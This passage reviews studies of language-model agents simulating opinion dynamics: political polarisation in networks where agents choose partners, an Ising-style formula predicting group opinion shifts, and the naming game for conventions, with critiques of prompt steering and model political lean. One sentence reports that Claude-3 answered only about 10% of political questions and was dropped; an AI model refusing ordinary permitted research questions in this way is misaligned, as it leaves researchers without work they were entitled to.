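In each run, the agents discussed either party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Each agent held one of five positions, numbered here from −2 (left) to 2 (right). On party allegiance, −2 meant strong support for the Democratic Party, 0 meant no tendency either way, and 2 meant strong support for the Republican Party. At the start, 40% of agents were neutral, 20% held each moderate position and 10% held each extreme one. The prompts described each agent only as a person who cared about the issue and held a given position on it, with no age, occupation or personality.

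The starting network was close to a ring in which each agent was tied to about four nearest neighbours. The researchers built it with the Watts–Strogatz model, which starts from such a ring and moves each tie to a random agent with a fixed probability. They set that probability at 0.001, so only about two of the 2,000 ties would have moved. They assigned opinions at random, so neighbours were no more likely to agree than unconnected agents.

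Each round had three stages:

1. Every agent wrote about 50 words, in the style of a tweet, to persuade itself of its own position.
2. The agent then considered a partner, either an existing contact or a stranger. It received the partner's position and reasons, and answered whether it would enjoy continuing to share its thoughts with that person. If it answered no, the program assigned a random new partner. The agent could then write a short message to win the partner over, and a tie formed between them.
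3. The agent read the messages from its contacts, alongside its own position and reasons. It chose one of the five positions and explained the choice, and the explanation became its supporting message in the next round.

The researchers treated this choice as the agent's stated opinion, so no second model scored the texts. All the main results come from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Most runs used 1,000 agents, but the tests of individual traits used only 100 because of the cost.

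### The middle empties

By the end, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5%, 0.4% and 5.1% on the three issues. Piao and colleagues summarise such changes with a "polarisation level", the average distance from neutral, where $f_k$ is the share of agents at position $k$:

$$L=\sum_{k=-2}^{2}|k|\,f_k$$

The starting distribution has a level of 0.8, and the maximum is 2. The level measures how extreme opinions are but not how divided they are, since it would be 2 whether every agent chose position 2 or the population split evenly between −2 and 2. The evidence for two camps therefore has to come from the distribution of opinions and from the network.

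The network divided as agents talked more with their own camp and less with opponents and neutral agents. Modularity, which measures how much denser ties are within groups than expected by chance, rose on all three issues. On gun control and abortion it passed 0.3, a common threshold for clearly separate communities. When asked to rate one another from 1 to 5, agents gave their lowest ratings to members of the opposing camp and sometimes described them as "rigid" or "opinionated", though most descriptions were positive.

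The median agent received 48.2% of its contact from like-minded agents, and 29.1% of agents received more than three quarters from them. Piao and colleagues note that these figures are close to Facebook's in 2020, 50.4% and 20.6%. The resemblance is weaker than it looks because these agents, unlike people on Facebook, discussed only politics. Also, in a population split evenly in two, an agent that picked partners at random would hear from its own side about half the time. Modularity is better evidence of sorting because it corrects for chance.

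### Why the left-leaning camp was larger

The left-leaning camp was larger. Its members also attracted more contacts, making up 86.7% of the 20 agents with the most incoming ties. Two possible causes are that left-leaning agents argued better and that the underlying model itself leaned left.

To separate the two, the researchers paired agents who held the same position and had one persuade the other of it. Nobody in such a pair has a reason to move, so any movement must come from the model. They measured it as the average number of steps an agent moved along the scale, with equal weight for each starting position:

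$$S=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=-2}^{2}\sum_{k'=-2}^{2}P_{kk'}\,|k-k'|$$

Here $P_{kk'}$ is the probability that an agent at position $k$ ends at $k'$, and perfectly consistent agents would score zero. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after hearing an argument for their own side, but left-leaning agents did not switch to the right. In one case, a strongly Republican agent received a message praising conservatives for their commitment to economic growth, personal responsibility and individual freedom. The agent replied that it had reconsidered and that liberals fitted those values better.

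The direction depends on the model. Simulations with GPT-4o and ChatGLM also leaned left, but those with Llama-3 leaned right. Agents in another study, described in the next section, also drifted rightward. The researchers tried Claude-3 too, but dropped it because it answered only about 10% of the political questions.

To reduce the imbalance between the camps, the researchers had each agent check its own output at every stage. The agent judged whether a reader could tell its position from a supporting message it had written, whether its message to a partner was persuasive enough, and whether a change in its opinion was plausible given what it had read. If an answer was no, the agent tried again, and it skipped the stage if it used up its permitted attempts. With self-checking, the left and right camps became roughly equal in size on all three issues. Self-checking also reduced the imbalance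 when the agents ran on GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3.

More than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once, and agents needed an average of more than four retries per update on party allegiance. Self-checking removes a political lean, but it also makes every agent more stubborn, because an agent that sits out an update presumably keeps its old position. This is somewhat like the attachment in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except that agents are attached to their latest opinion instead of their first. Polarisation happened at a similar speed with and without the check, which suggests that neither the lean nor the extra stubbornness drove the agents away from neutral.

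Piao and colleagues used the balanced runs for their comparison with people. They divided the population into left, neutral and right, and found an average difference of 0.21 between the simulations and three sets of Twitter data, compared with 0.45 between the human datasets they collected. This is a lenient test, because the human datasets differ so much that many quite different simulations would fall within their range. One dataset from Twitter is 69% left-leaning and 19% right-leaning, while one from Facebook is 41% left-leaning and 46% right-leaning.

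A simulation that matches overall proportions can also be wrong about individuals. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Aiello, 2026) used language models to build networks for personas based on American survey respondents, then compared each persona's contacts with the political contacts the respondent had reported. Some models separated Democrats from Republicans more sharply than the respondents did. Networks with about the same overall sorting could still give the same persona different contacts.

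### Two lasting camps required a choice of partners

The study included a control in which agents could not choose their partners. In one version they always talked to random agents, and in the other they kept their original contacts throughout. In both versions, one camp grew to about 75% of the population instead of two balanced camps forming.

This fits the rewiring theory described earlier. Unlike in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the agents turned down partners themselves, so the clusters are some evidence of how the model responds to disagreement. However, each agent saw a label with its partner's position before it answered, and was asked whether it would *enjoy* continuing, which may have encouraged it to prefer agreement.

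A plausible explanation for the control result is that like-minded contacts protect a camp. When agents sort themselves, those on the right mostly receive arguments for the right, which partly offset the model's pull towards the left. Without sorting, they lose this protection. A later result supports this explanation, because only agents in the right-leaning camp became more moderate when the researchers introduced random contact into a network that had already split.

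Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, gave similar evidence. At a temperature of 0.5, agents replaced 1.32% of their ties per round, less than half the rate at the usual setting of 1. They also sorted into camps less and became less extreme. They changed their opinions slightly less often, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the slower replacement of ties is the more likely explanation for the reduced sorting and extremity.

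### Like-minded contact, opponents and influencers

To find out what made individual agents more extreme, the researchers tracked how far each one moved in the direction it already leaned:

$$c_i=(x_{i,t}-x_{i,t-1})\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_{i,t-1})$$

A positive value means agent $i$ moved to a more extreme position on its own side. Contact with same-camp agents who held strong positions tended to produce positive values. This reinforcement also occurs in the model by Baumann and colleagues. Contact with opponents sometimes produced positive values too, which the researchers interpret as a backfire effect.

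The backfire effect appeared in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents. It was also uncommon in the field experiments with people, but the two findings are hard to compare. The percentages are shares of all agents, and few agents were surrounded by opponents, so they do not show how often agents backfire when they meet opposition. The agents had also partly chosen their own contacts, so those who ended up among opponents may have differed from the rest. The Twitter experiment avoided this problem through random assignment.

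A bigger limitation is that the formula gives a neutral agent a $c_i$ of zero wherever it moves next, because the agent's sign is zero. The analysis can explain why partisans became stronger partisans, but it leaves out agents' movement away from neutrality, which was the largest change in the simulation on at least two of the three issues.

In further tests, the researchers told some agents that they had a particular trait, such as selective exposure (a preference for like-minded partners) or confirmation bias (a tendency to interpret messages in line with existing views). The more agents had either trait, the higher the polarisation level. Three other traits, including stereotyping, had the same effect. These results show that agents follow such instructions, but they are weak evidence that the same biases influenced runs without the instructions.

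The influencer test is more useful because it changed the messages but not the agents' traits. The researchers added equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing influencers, who sent the same messages to everyone. Partisan influencers raised the polarisation level, and strongly partisan ones did so more than moderate ones. Neutral influencers lowered it by 28.2%.

### Trying to undo the split

Piao and colleagues then tested five interventions on the network that had discussed party allegiance. They applied each one from round 35, when the network had settled into two camps, until round 40.

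| Intervention | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random contact | Agents talked to random partners | Less extreme, but only in the right-leaning camp |
| Moderate opponents | Agents received messages only from moderate members of the other camp | About 2% |
| No selective exposure | The prompt for choosing partners ruled out a preference for similar views | Limited effect according to the main text |
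| Open-mindedness | The prompt for updating opinions ruled out confirmation bias | 11.8% reduction in polarisation level |
| Neutral influencer | One neutral source wrote to every agent | 8.8% reduction in polarisation level |

According to the main text, the two most effective interventions were the neutral influencer and open-mindedness, but according to the supplement they were the neutral influencer and the ban on selective exposure. The ranking of the five interventions is therefore less certain than the direction of their effects, since all five reduced polarisation to some degree.

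The ban on selective exposure was meant to diversify agents' contacts, but it unexpectedly preserved the echo chambers. Agents received a new partner only when they turned down the current one. Once the prompt discouraged them from being selective, their existing ties stopped changing, and by round 35 most of those ties were to agents who agreed with them.

The effect of open-mindedness depended heavily on how the researchers induced it. The 11.8% reduction came from telling agents in the prompt that they did not have confirmation bias. In a separate experiment on abortion, the researchers adapted a method psychologists had used with people, showing agents a fictitious study that linked open-mindedness to success in life and asking them to explain the link. The link was accepted by 95% of agents, compared with 80% of people in the original experiment, but the agents' polarisation fell by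 only about 1%, which was not significant. Polarisation fell significantly when the researchers also replaced the agents' partners with opponents, and it fell more than with opponents alone. Open-mindedness apparently had little effect unless agents encountered opposing views.

Of the five interventions, the neutral influencer is the easiest to imagine on a real platform, and the researchers suggest that neutral bots could play this role. But the simulated influencer sent every agent up to two messages each round, while agents started with about four ordinary contacts. It could therefore supply about a third of what an agent read at the start, and no news outlet has close to that share of what everyone reads about an issue. The interventions also applied to all agents at once, so they can't be compared directly with the feed experiments on people.

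### Did the split emerge without built-in rules?

The claim is correct in that no formula in the simulation makes agents polarise, but the prompts contain a good deal of structure. The researchers assigned every agent a position on a scale with two named sides, had it persuade itself of that position each round, and invited it to persuade others. In the update prompt, they asked whether the agent had "been persuaded to decide your tendency". On party allegiance, the neutral option was to have no tendency, so the question may have nudged neutral agents towards a side.

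Small changes in wording can have large effects on such networks, as *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) showed on a simulated version of Twitter. The agents' personas came from a survey of American voters, and with the full personas almost no ties formed between supporters of different parties. The researchers then removed a few partisan lines: first a list of people and groups the agent loved or hated, then its party, then its 2020 vote. The agents still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of political concerns.

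Removing the love-and-hate list and the party together produced the largest increase in ties across party lines. When the vote was removed as well, the share of such ties came close to the 21.5% another team measured among American legislators on Twitter. Removing the same lines only from the profiles other agents could see made little difference, so the division came mainly from each agent's own instructions. No version of the personas matched all the human data. The agents' prompts in the earlier study contained little besides a political position, so the division there may also have come from the prompts.

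Another worry is that the model recognises the situation and acts out what it has read. GPT-3.5's training text included a great deal about gun control, abortion and the hostility between American parties. A wider audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), suggests that both problems are common. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies of simulated societies. Six recent language models, given only the instructions from each study, identified what the experiment was about in 65.2% of cases. The same models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. However, they agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to object to harmless descriptions of personality.

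The audit team also repeated five experiments with less steering. In one about fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When the team removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. The team did not repeat the study by Piao and colleagues, so the audit is a reason to be suspicious of that study but not direct evidence against it.

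Piao and colleagues' robustness checks are a substantial reply. The split appeared with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3, at three temperatures, and in a network of 2,000 agents. It also appeared from four starting networks, including one with a few highly connected agents. Even when 80% of agents began neutral and none held a strong position, two camps eventually formed, though more slowly. Agents also split over immigration. But when the topic was whether the Earth is flat, every agent strongly rejected the idea within ten rounds, so the procedure does not divide agents on every subject.

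The flat-Earth result rules out the simplest objection, that the prompts always create two camps, but it is weaker evidence against the other objections. All the agents ended at the same extreme position, so their "polarisation level" was 2, the maximum, even though they agreed completely. We would expect this if the prompts push agents away from neutral and the model's knowledge of the topic determines how many sides there are. The agents split on issues that famously divide Americans and agreed on one that science has settled, and a model that had merely learned this pattern from its training text would do the same.

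None of the checks varied the instructions to persuade, hid the partners' positions, or used an invented issue on which the model could not know the sides. The models are also old, and newer ones might behave differently. In the audit, recent models recognised experiments more often than earlier models had in a smaller pilot review, so repeating the study with a current model would not necessarily make it a better guide to how people behave.

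The wording of the prompts or the model's training data could explain why agents moved away from neutral positions and which sides they chose. Neither easily explains the difference between the networks, because agents with the same model and the same issues formed two balanced camps when they could choose their partners, but one camp dominated when they could not.

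## Ten thousand small groups of agents and a model that predicts them

Agents could not choose their partners in the control runs by Piao and colleagues. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied the same situation on a much larger scale. They ran more than 10,000 groups of AI agents on fixed networks, then adapted a formula from the physics of magnetism to predict each agent's next opinion.

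### Thirty-two agents and eight rounds

Each group had 32 agents, all running on the same small language model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each group discussed one question with two answers to choose from. Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems with one right and one plausible wrong answer. The other twenty were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the political statements, the agents played personas based on real survey respondents. For mathematics, each agent received the worked solution to a different problem, so that expertise varied within the group.

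The main analysis covers 9,600 groups, with four runs for each combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks. In the random networks, agents had an average of 3.5 neighbours, and the researchers marked each tie at random as friendly or unfriendly. They also used square and triangular grids, in which all ties were friendly.

Each round had three steps:

1. The agent received its neighbours' latest messages in two lists, one from sources it "tends to agree with" and one from sources it "tends to disagree with".
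2. It answered the question five times without reasoning first. Each answer counted as +1 or −1, and the average was the agent's opinion.
3. It wrote a two-sentence message that gave its majority answer and one reason for it.

Before the first round, agents answered without seeing any messages. They had no memory between rounds, even of their own previous answer. This is unrealistic, but it avoids a problem Fadel and colleagues found, where agents changed their stance after rereading their own text. Here an agent that received no messages would get an identical prompt every round, so any systematic change must come from the messages.

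El and colleagues first asked every agent each candidate question eight times, and kept the questions with the most varied answers. Otherwise many opinions would have been fixed from the start, and interaction could not have changed them. The results therefore apply to questions on which the language model's answers vary.

### Indifference, polarisation and consensus

An average opinion near zero can mean that agents disagree strongly or that none of them has a firm view. To separate the two, El and colleagues measured both the net opinion $n$ and the conviction $c$ of a group, where $\bar{o}_i$ is agent $i$'s average over its five answers:

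$$n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{o}_i,\qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{o}_i^{\,2}$$

If 16 agents always answer +1 and the other 16 always answer −1, then $n=0$ and $c=1$, which is polarisation. If half the agents are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, $n$ is still 0 but $c$ is only 0.04, which is indifference. In a consensus, conviction and the size of the net opinion are both high. The polarisation index from earlier equals $c-n^2$, so it is 1 in the first case, 0.04 in the second and 0 when all agents always give the same answer.

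Conviction rose over the rounds for every model and both kinds of question. Groups moved out of indifference, and the share in consensus grew steadily. But the sizes of the three categories mean little, because the researchers set the cut-offs separately for each model and question type so that each category held about a third of the observations. For Gemma on mathematics, a group with high conviction counted as polarised unless its net opinion exceeded 0.994. One dissenting answer among the group's 160 was enough to make it count as polarised, because it lowered net opinion to 0.9875. For GPT-4o-mini on politics, a split of 70% to 30% could count as consensus.

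A second classification uses the same cut-off for every model. A group has a clear majority if its net opinion is at least 0.2 in either direction, which means that at least 60% of the answers agree. Comparing the start with the end gives five trajectories:

| Trajectory | Before any messages | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent split | No clear majority | No clear majority |
| Convergence | No clear majority | Clear majority |
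| Persistent majority | Clear majority | Same majority |
| Divergence | Clear majority | No clear majority |
| Majority switch | Clear majority | Opposite majority |

Divergence and majority switches reached 11–12% with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, so groups did not always settle on the side that led at the start. Chance also played a large part, as repeated runs with the same personas, network and question often followed different trajectories. Occasionally the network determined the outcome. One group kept its original side in all four runs on a random network but changed sides in all four on a square grid.

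Most individual agents never changed sides. Among those that did, the most common pattern was to change more than twice. Some of this switching may come from the procedure, in which all agents update at once and none remembers its last answer. Two neighbours that follow each other can therefore keep swapping opinions, as in the DeGroot model.

### A formula from magnetism

The Ising model describes a magnet whose atoms each point up or down. Two neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way, and heat makes atoms flip at random. Maya Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also applies this model to agents, and interprets energy as an agent's dissatisfaction with its current position. In the mathematics, energy indicates which combinations of opinions are more likely, and an agent doesn't have to feel dissatisfied for the model to apply.

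To apply the model, El and colleagues reduced each agent's opinion to a side, $s_i=+1$ or $s_i=-1$. They wrote $J_{ij}=+1$ for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie. Each agent also has a built-in preference $g_i$, which is positive if its persona leans towards +1 on this question. The energy of the whole group is

$$E(s)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_i s_j-\sum_i g_i s_i$$

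Energy is lower when friendly neighbours agree, when unfriendly neighbours disagree and when agents follow their own preferences. The double sum has a factor of one half because it counts every pair twice.

Now hold everyone's opinion fixed except agent $i$'s. The part of the energy that depends on this agent is $-s_if_i$, where

$$f_i=\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_j+g_i$$

Choosing −1 instead of +1 therefore raises the energy by $2f_i$. In the Ising model the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, at a rate $\beta$, so the probability that agent $i$ chooses +1 is

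$$P(s_i=+1)=\frac{e^{\beta f_i}}{e^{\beta f_i}+e^{-\beta f_i}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta f_i}}$$

This is the S-shaped logistic function $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, with $h=2\beta f_i$. It gives 50% when the pressures cancel and approaches 0% or 100% as they become one-sided.

In this version, unfriendly neighbours push exactly as hard as friendly ones pull. The researchers dropped that assumption and let the data determine the two strengths. They wrote the result with three coefficients, but it is equivalent to a simpler form with one weight for friendly neighbours and one for unfriendly neighbours:

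$$P(s_i=+1)=\sigma(h_i),\qquad h_i=w_F\sum_{\text{friendly } j}s_j+w_U\sum_{\text{unfriendly } j}s_j+g_i$$

If $w_U$ is negative, an unfriendly neighbour pushes the agent away. If it is positive, the agent moves towards even its unfriendly neighbours.

The researchers estimated $g_i$ from numerical summaries of the persona and the question. They used half the questions to find the values of all the coefficients that made the observed changes of opinion most probable, and kept the other half for testing.

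### Social temperature

Heat makes atoms less responsive to their neighbours. Dividing $h_i$ by a "social temperature" $\mathcal{T}$ adds a similar effect to the formula, giving $P=\sigma(h_i/\mathcal{T})$. A higher social temperature brings every choice closer to a coin toss, and the fitted formula corresponds to $\mathcal{T}=1$. Social temperature is separate from the language model's own temperature setting.

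Consider an agent with no preference of its own and three friendly neighbours, each with a weight of 2. If two neighbours favour +1 and one favours −1, then $h=2+2-2=2$, and the agent has an 88% chance of choosing +1 at $\mathcal{T}=1$ and a 62% chance at $\mathcal{T}=4$. If all three neighbours favour +1, the chances rise to 99.8% and 82%.

Suppose a large population consists of such agents, 55% of them favour +1, and each agent's neighbours are a random sample of the population. Averaged over all the combinations of neighbours an agent might have, the share at +1 after one round is 56.6% at $\mathcal{T}=1$ and 53.3% at $\mathcal{T}=4$. At $\mathcal{T}=1$ the majority keeps growing until more than 99% of agents agree, while at $\mathcal{T}=4$ it shrinks back to an even split. The critical temperature, here about 2.1, separates these two behaviours.

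El and colleagues found the critical temperature for the fitted groups by running the formula for 500 rounds at each of 41 temperatures and looking for the one at which the size of the net opinion fluctuated most. On average, the critical temperature was above 1 for all four models and both kinds of question, so the groups were in the range where small majorities tend to grow.

This is probably only part of the reason conviction builds up. Selecting questions with varied answers guaranteed that conviction would start low. The first messages also give agents new information, which could make their answers more consistent even without feedback between agents. The continued growth of consensus in later rounds is better evidence of feedback.

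### How well the formula predicts

Agents rarely change sides, so a rule that always predicts "no change" can be highly accurate yet miss every change. El and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to changes and non-changes, and also to the two answers. Always predicting "no change" scores 50% on this measure when predicting the next round.

A more demanding test compares the full formula with one that includes the persona, the question and the whole group's average opinion, but not who is tied to whom. This group-average formula represents a general tendency to follow the majority, which *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) measures in larger groups. The table shows balanced accuracy on new questions and new random networks, first for the group-average formula and then for the full one. To predict a whole run, the formulas received only the initial opinions.

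| Language model | Politics, next round | Politics, whole run | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.2 / 86.3 | 57.2 / 77.2 | 65.3 / 85.0 | 55.5 / 65.9 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 67.9 / 75.1 | 65.8 / 66.8 | 72.7 / 80.8 | 68.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.6 / 78.8 | 65.5 / 69.2 | 73.4 / 85.2 | 61.1 / 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 / 80.8 | 57.4 / 69.5 | 64.5 / 76.4 | 60.5 / 60.8 |

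When predicting the next round, the full formula wins by 7 to 27 percentage points, so the ties clearly matter. Over a whole run its errors accumulate, and for Gemma and Llama on mathematics it is barely better than the group average. By plain accuracy, the group average beats it over whole mathematics runs with Gemma and Qwen. The abstract's claim that the formula "outperforms all standard baselines" is right for balanced accuracy in these tests, but the margin is sometimes tiny.

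The formula also worked on kinds of network the researchers had not used to fit it. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 85–98% for the next round and 60–89% over whole runs. The grids may have been easier to predict because they contained no unfriendly ties.

El and colleagues then used the formula to simulate whole groups, drawing each choice at random according to its probability. The predicted shares of the five trajectories were wrong by an average of about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. The formula is therefore more useful for forecasting the mix of outcomes across many groups than the outcome of a single group.

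A formula that used only the persona and the question, without social influence, scored close to 50% for every model except Gemma, where it reached about 60%. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for agents on a square grid, where the language model's built-in bias mattered far more than the neighbours did. If so, agreement among many agents is no better evidence than the same agent answering many times. The two results may be compatible, because El and colleagues excluded questions that a model always answers the same way, and built-in bias would be strongest on those questions.

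### Unfriendly ties barely push

Setting the push of unfriendly ties equal to the pull of friendly ones made the predictions much worse, in some cases no better than chance. The fitted weights show why:

| Language model | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
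| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

In six of the eight cases, the weight on unfriendly ties is positive, so agents moved slightly towards neighbours they had been told they tended to disagree with. El and colleagues conclude that friendly ties attract more strongly than unfriendly ties repel, which is true but understates this result. Only GPT-4o-mini on political statements clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours. With no preference of its own and a single neighbour, a GPT-4o-mini agent would side with a friendly neighbour 95% of the time on politics and with an unfriendly one 38% of the time. For Llama the figures are 91% and 58%.

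*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) also found, in a different set-up, that agents tended not to move away from opposing opinions. When an agent with a strong opinion faced a hostile neighbour, all five models tested either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or stayed where they were. Two communities that began with opinions far apart converged unless the researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias.

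Weak repulsion favours consensus, since two camps in constant contact need something to keep them apart. El and colleagues note that strong preferences on opposite sides could keep them apart. The design of the networks also made lasting camps less likely. Camps held apart by repulsion need friendly ties within each camp and unfriendly ties between them. The researchers marked ties as friendly or unfriendly at random, which would usually have put contradictory pressures on an agent, such as two friendly neighbours who were unfriendly to each other.

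The friendly weights also call for caution, because the prompt told each agent that it tended to agree with certain sources, then showed it what those sources thought. A large weight may mostly reflect the language model following this description. The paper does not test how much influence the same messages would have without the labels, so we cannot infer from the weights how much agents trust one another when nobody has instructed them to.

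### Why groups moved towards the right answer

With all four models, groups working on mathematics changed from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. The improvement was strong for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen. Llama's groups, however, drifted towards one of the two answer options regardless of its content, and the other option's share of answers fell from 39% to 16%. Each option was correct half the time, so accuracy could not exceed 66% with that split.

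To explain the improvement, El and colleagues fitted separate weights for neighbours who currently held the right answer and those who held the wrong one. In all four models, friendly neighbours had more influence when they held the right answer than when they held the wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini the weights were 3.22 and 2.91, so the first was about a tenth higher. Unfriendly neighbours also had more influence when they were right, with weights of 0.23 and 0.08.

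The researchers conclude that agents with the right answer pull hardest, but the same numbers have another interpretation. Take a GPT-4o-mini agent with three friendly neighbours, two right and one wrong. Their combined pressure towards the right answer is $2\times3.22-2.91=3.53$. We get the same total by giving every neighbour the average weight of 3.065 and adding a constant push of 0.465 towards the right answer:

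$$3.065\times(2-1)+0.465=3.53$$

The two calculations also agree when one of three neighbours is right and two are wrong, or for any other split. So the fit can hardly distinguish agents who are more persuasive when they are right from agents who lean towards the right answer after reading any messages at all. Only differences in the number of neighbours could help separate these explanations.

Either explanation is plausible given the prompts. The agents had to give a "snap judgement", without working through the problem, but their messages included a reason. Reading a few short arguments may have replaced some of the reasoning that the prompt ruled out. If so, the gain would probably be smaller for agents that could think before answering. El and colleagues make a similar comparison with methods that improve a model's answers by giving it more computation.

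### The drift to the right

Political statements have no answer key, so the researchers looked at whether groups moved left or right. They used twelve statements, six that were right-leaning to agree with and six that were left-leaning, so that a general tendency to agree would cancel out. The share of groups whose net opinion leaned right changed as follows:

| Language model | Before any messages | After eight rounds | Groups moving left to right | Groups moving right to left |
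|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | Slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Piao and colleagues found a mostly leftward drift, except in Llama-3. Different language models explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it, since Llama-3.1 did not drift right in this study.

The studies also set initial opinions differently. Piao and colleagues assigned their agents a balanced set of positions, so a model's leaning could appear only as movement away from that balance. In the study by El and colleagues, agents formed their own first opinions from their personas, so a model's leaning could already influence those opinions. Most GPT-4o-mini groups, for example, leaned left at the start and still did at the end, even though the net movement was to the right. Whether these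 groups appear to lean left or drift right therefore depends on whether a study measures final positions or change.

The choice of statements may matter as much. One of the "right-leaning" statements was that farm subsidies distort markets and should be phased out, a view many economists share whatever their politics. If agents tend to follow the better-sounding reason, some of the drift could arise because some statements are easier to defend in two sentences. With only twelve statements, a few of this kind could move the totals, however many groups discussed them. The result is good evidence that interaction can shift a group's political position, but weak evidence that language models in general pull groups to the right. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also found that interaction can magnify, create or overturn individual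 agents' preferences, so testing agents one at a time may not reveal which way a group will move.

### Newer models, memory and changing ties

The four main models are small, so El and colleagues also built a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both released in 2026. After refitting, the formula predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 81.9% on politics and 80.0% on mathematics, similar to its results for the small models. Over whole mathematics runs, however, it scored 67.4%, below the group-average formula's 70.9%. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on a single network and ran each question once. They reported only predictive accuracy for this group, so we don't know whether the newer models also drift to the right.

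Agents on real platforms usually have a record of what they have said. This memory would probably make them slower to change their opinions, and the formula would then need a term for each agent's previous opinion. The formula also uses only the side each message supports, so it cannot represent a single unusually good argument that changes many minds. El and colleagues warn against applying the results to people, and call any resemblance "a hypothesis for future work".

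The fixed network is the most important restriction for whether agents split or converge. The fitted weights suggest that agents in contact will usually converge, because friendly neighbours pull an agent's opinion strongly towards their own and unfriendly ones hardly push it away. But agents can split without any push if they can drop the neighbours they disagree with, as they could in the main simulation by Piao and colleagues.

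## Agents that converge on one answer

On fixed networks, the groups in the previous section mostly moved towards agreement, as agents had in an earlier study, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Those agents converged on the scientifically accurate position, and their opinions fragmented only after the researchers wrote confirmation bias into the prompts. Chuang and colleagues attributed the consensus to a built-in tendency to favour accurate information, which makes agents poor stand-ins for people who resist the scientific view on issues such as climate change.

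Accuracy can't fully explain convergence, though. Fadel and colleagues told 13 of their 25 agents to show confirmation bias, and most of their groups still converged, even though the questions were political and had no accurate answer. Researchers have looked for other causes of agreement by giving agents choices in which neither option is better.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two agents try to pick the same name without discussing it first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all using the same language model. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions but does not mention a larger group, and nothing rewards agreement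 across the group.

Suppose the only names are Q and M, and four agents run on Llama 3.1 70B. Ashery and colleagues measured how often this model picks each name after each history, so we can follow a likely sequence:

1. Agents 1 and 2 meet. Without a history, the model picks each name about half the time. Agent 1 plays Q, agent 2 plays M, and they fail. Agents 3 and 4 meet, both play M and succeed.
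2. Agent 1 meets agent 3. After a failure, agents nearly always switch to the partner's name, so agent 1 now plays M with a probability of 95%. After a success they nearly always stay, so agent 3 plays M with a probability of 99%, and the two match. Meanwhile agent 2 has switched to Q and fails with agent 4, which still plays M.
3. Agents 1 and 3 are now almost certain to play M again. Agent 2, after two failures, plays M with a probability of 85%. Only agent 4 is likely to try Q, and its next partner will probably play M.

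Each success makes a name more likely in the next interaction, so a small lead grows. In the main experiment, which used ten names, every model's groups settled on a single name, and for three of the four models this took about 15 rounds or fewer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 names also reached consensus.

Some letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. Sometimes this was because individual agents preferred those letters. With the whole alphabet available, groups settled on A because agents picked it from the start. But Llama's first choice between Q and M was statistically even, and its groups still favoured M.

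That preference came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The probability of M in the third interaction, averaged over the eight most likely histories, is 56%, a small advantage that later interactions enlarge.

A group that has settled on a name usually keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents that always used the other name. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert everyone else, depending on the model and the established name. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. Comparable experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, but the threshold for AI agents varies too widely to give a single figure for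 comparison.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint et al. used the two-name game to study group size. They measured each model's choice probabilities after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups without querying the model again. This let them run each case 1,000 times and study groups of thousands. The names were pairs of words such as "her" and "his", many of them linked to social stereotypes.

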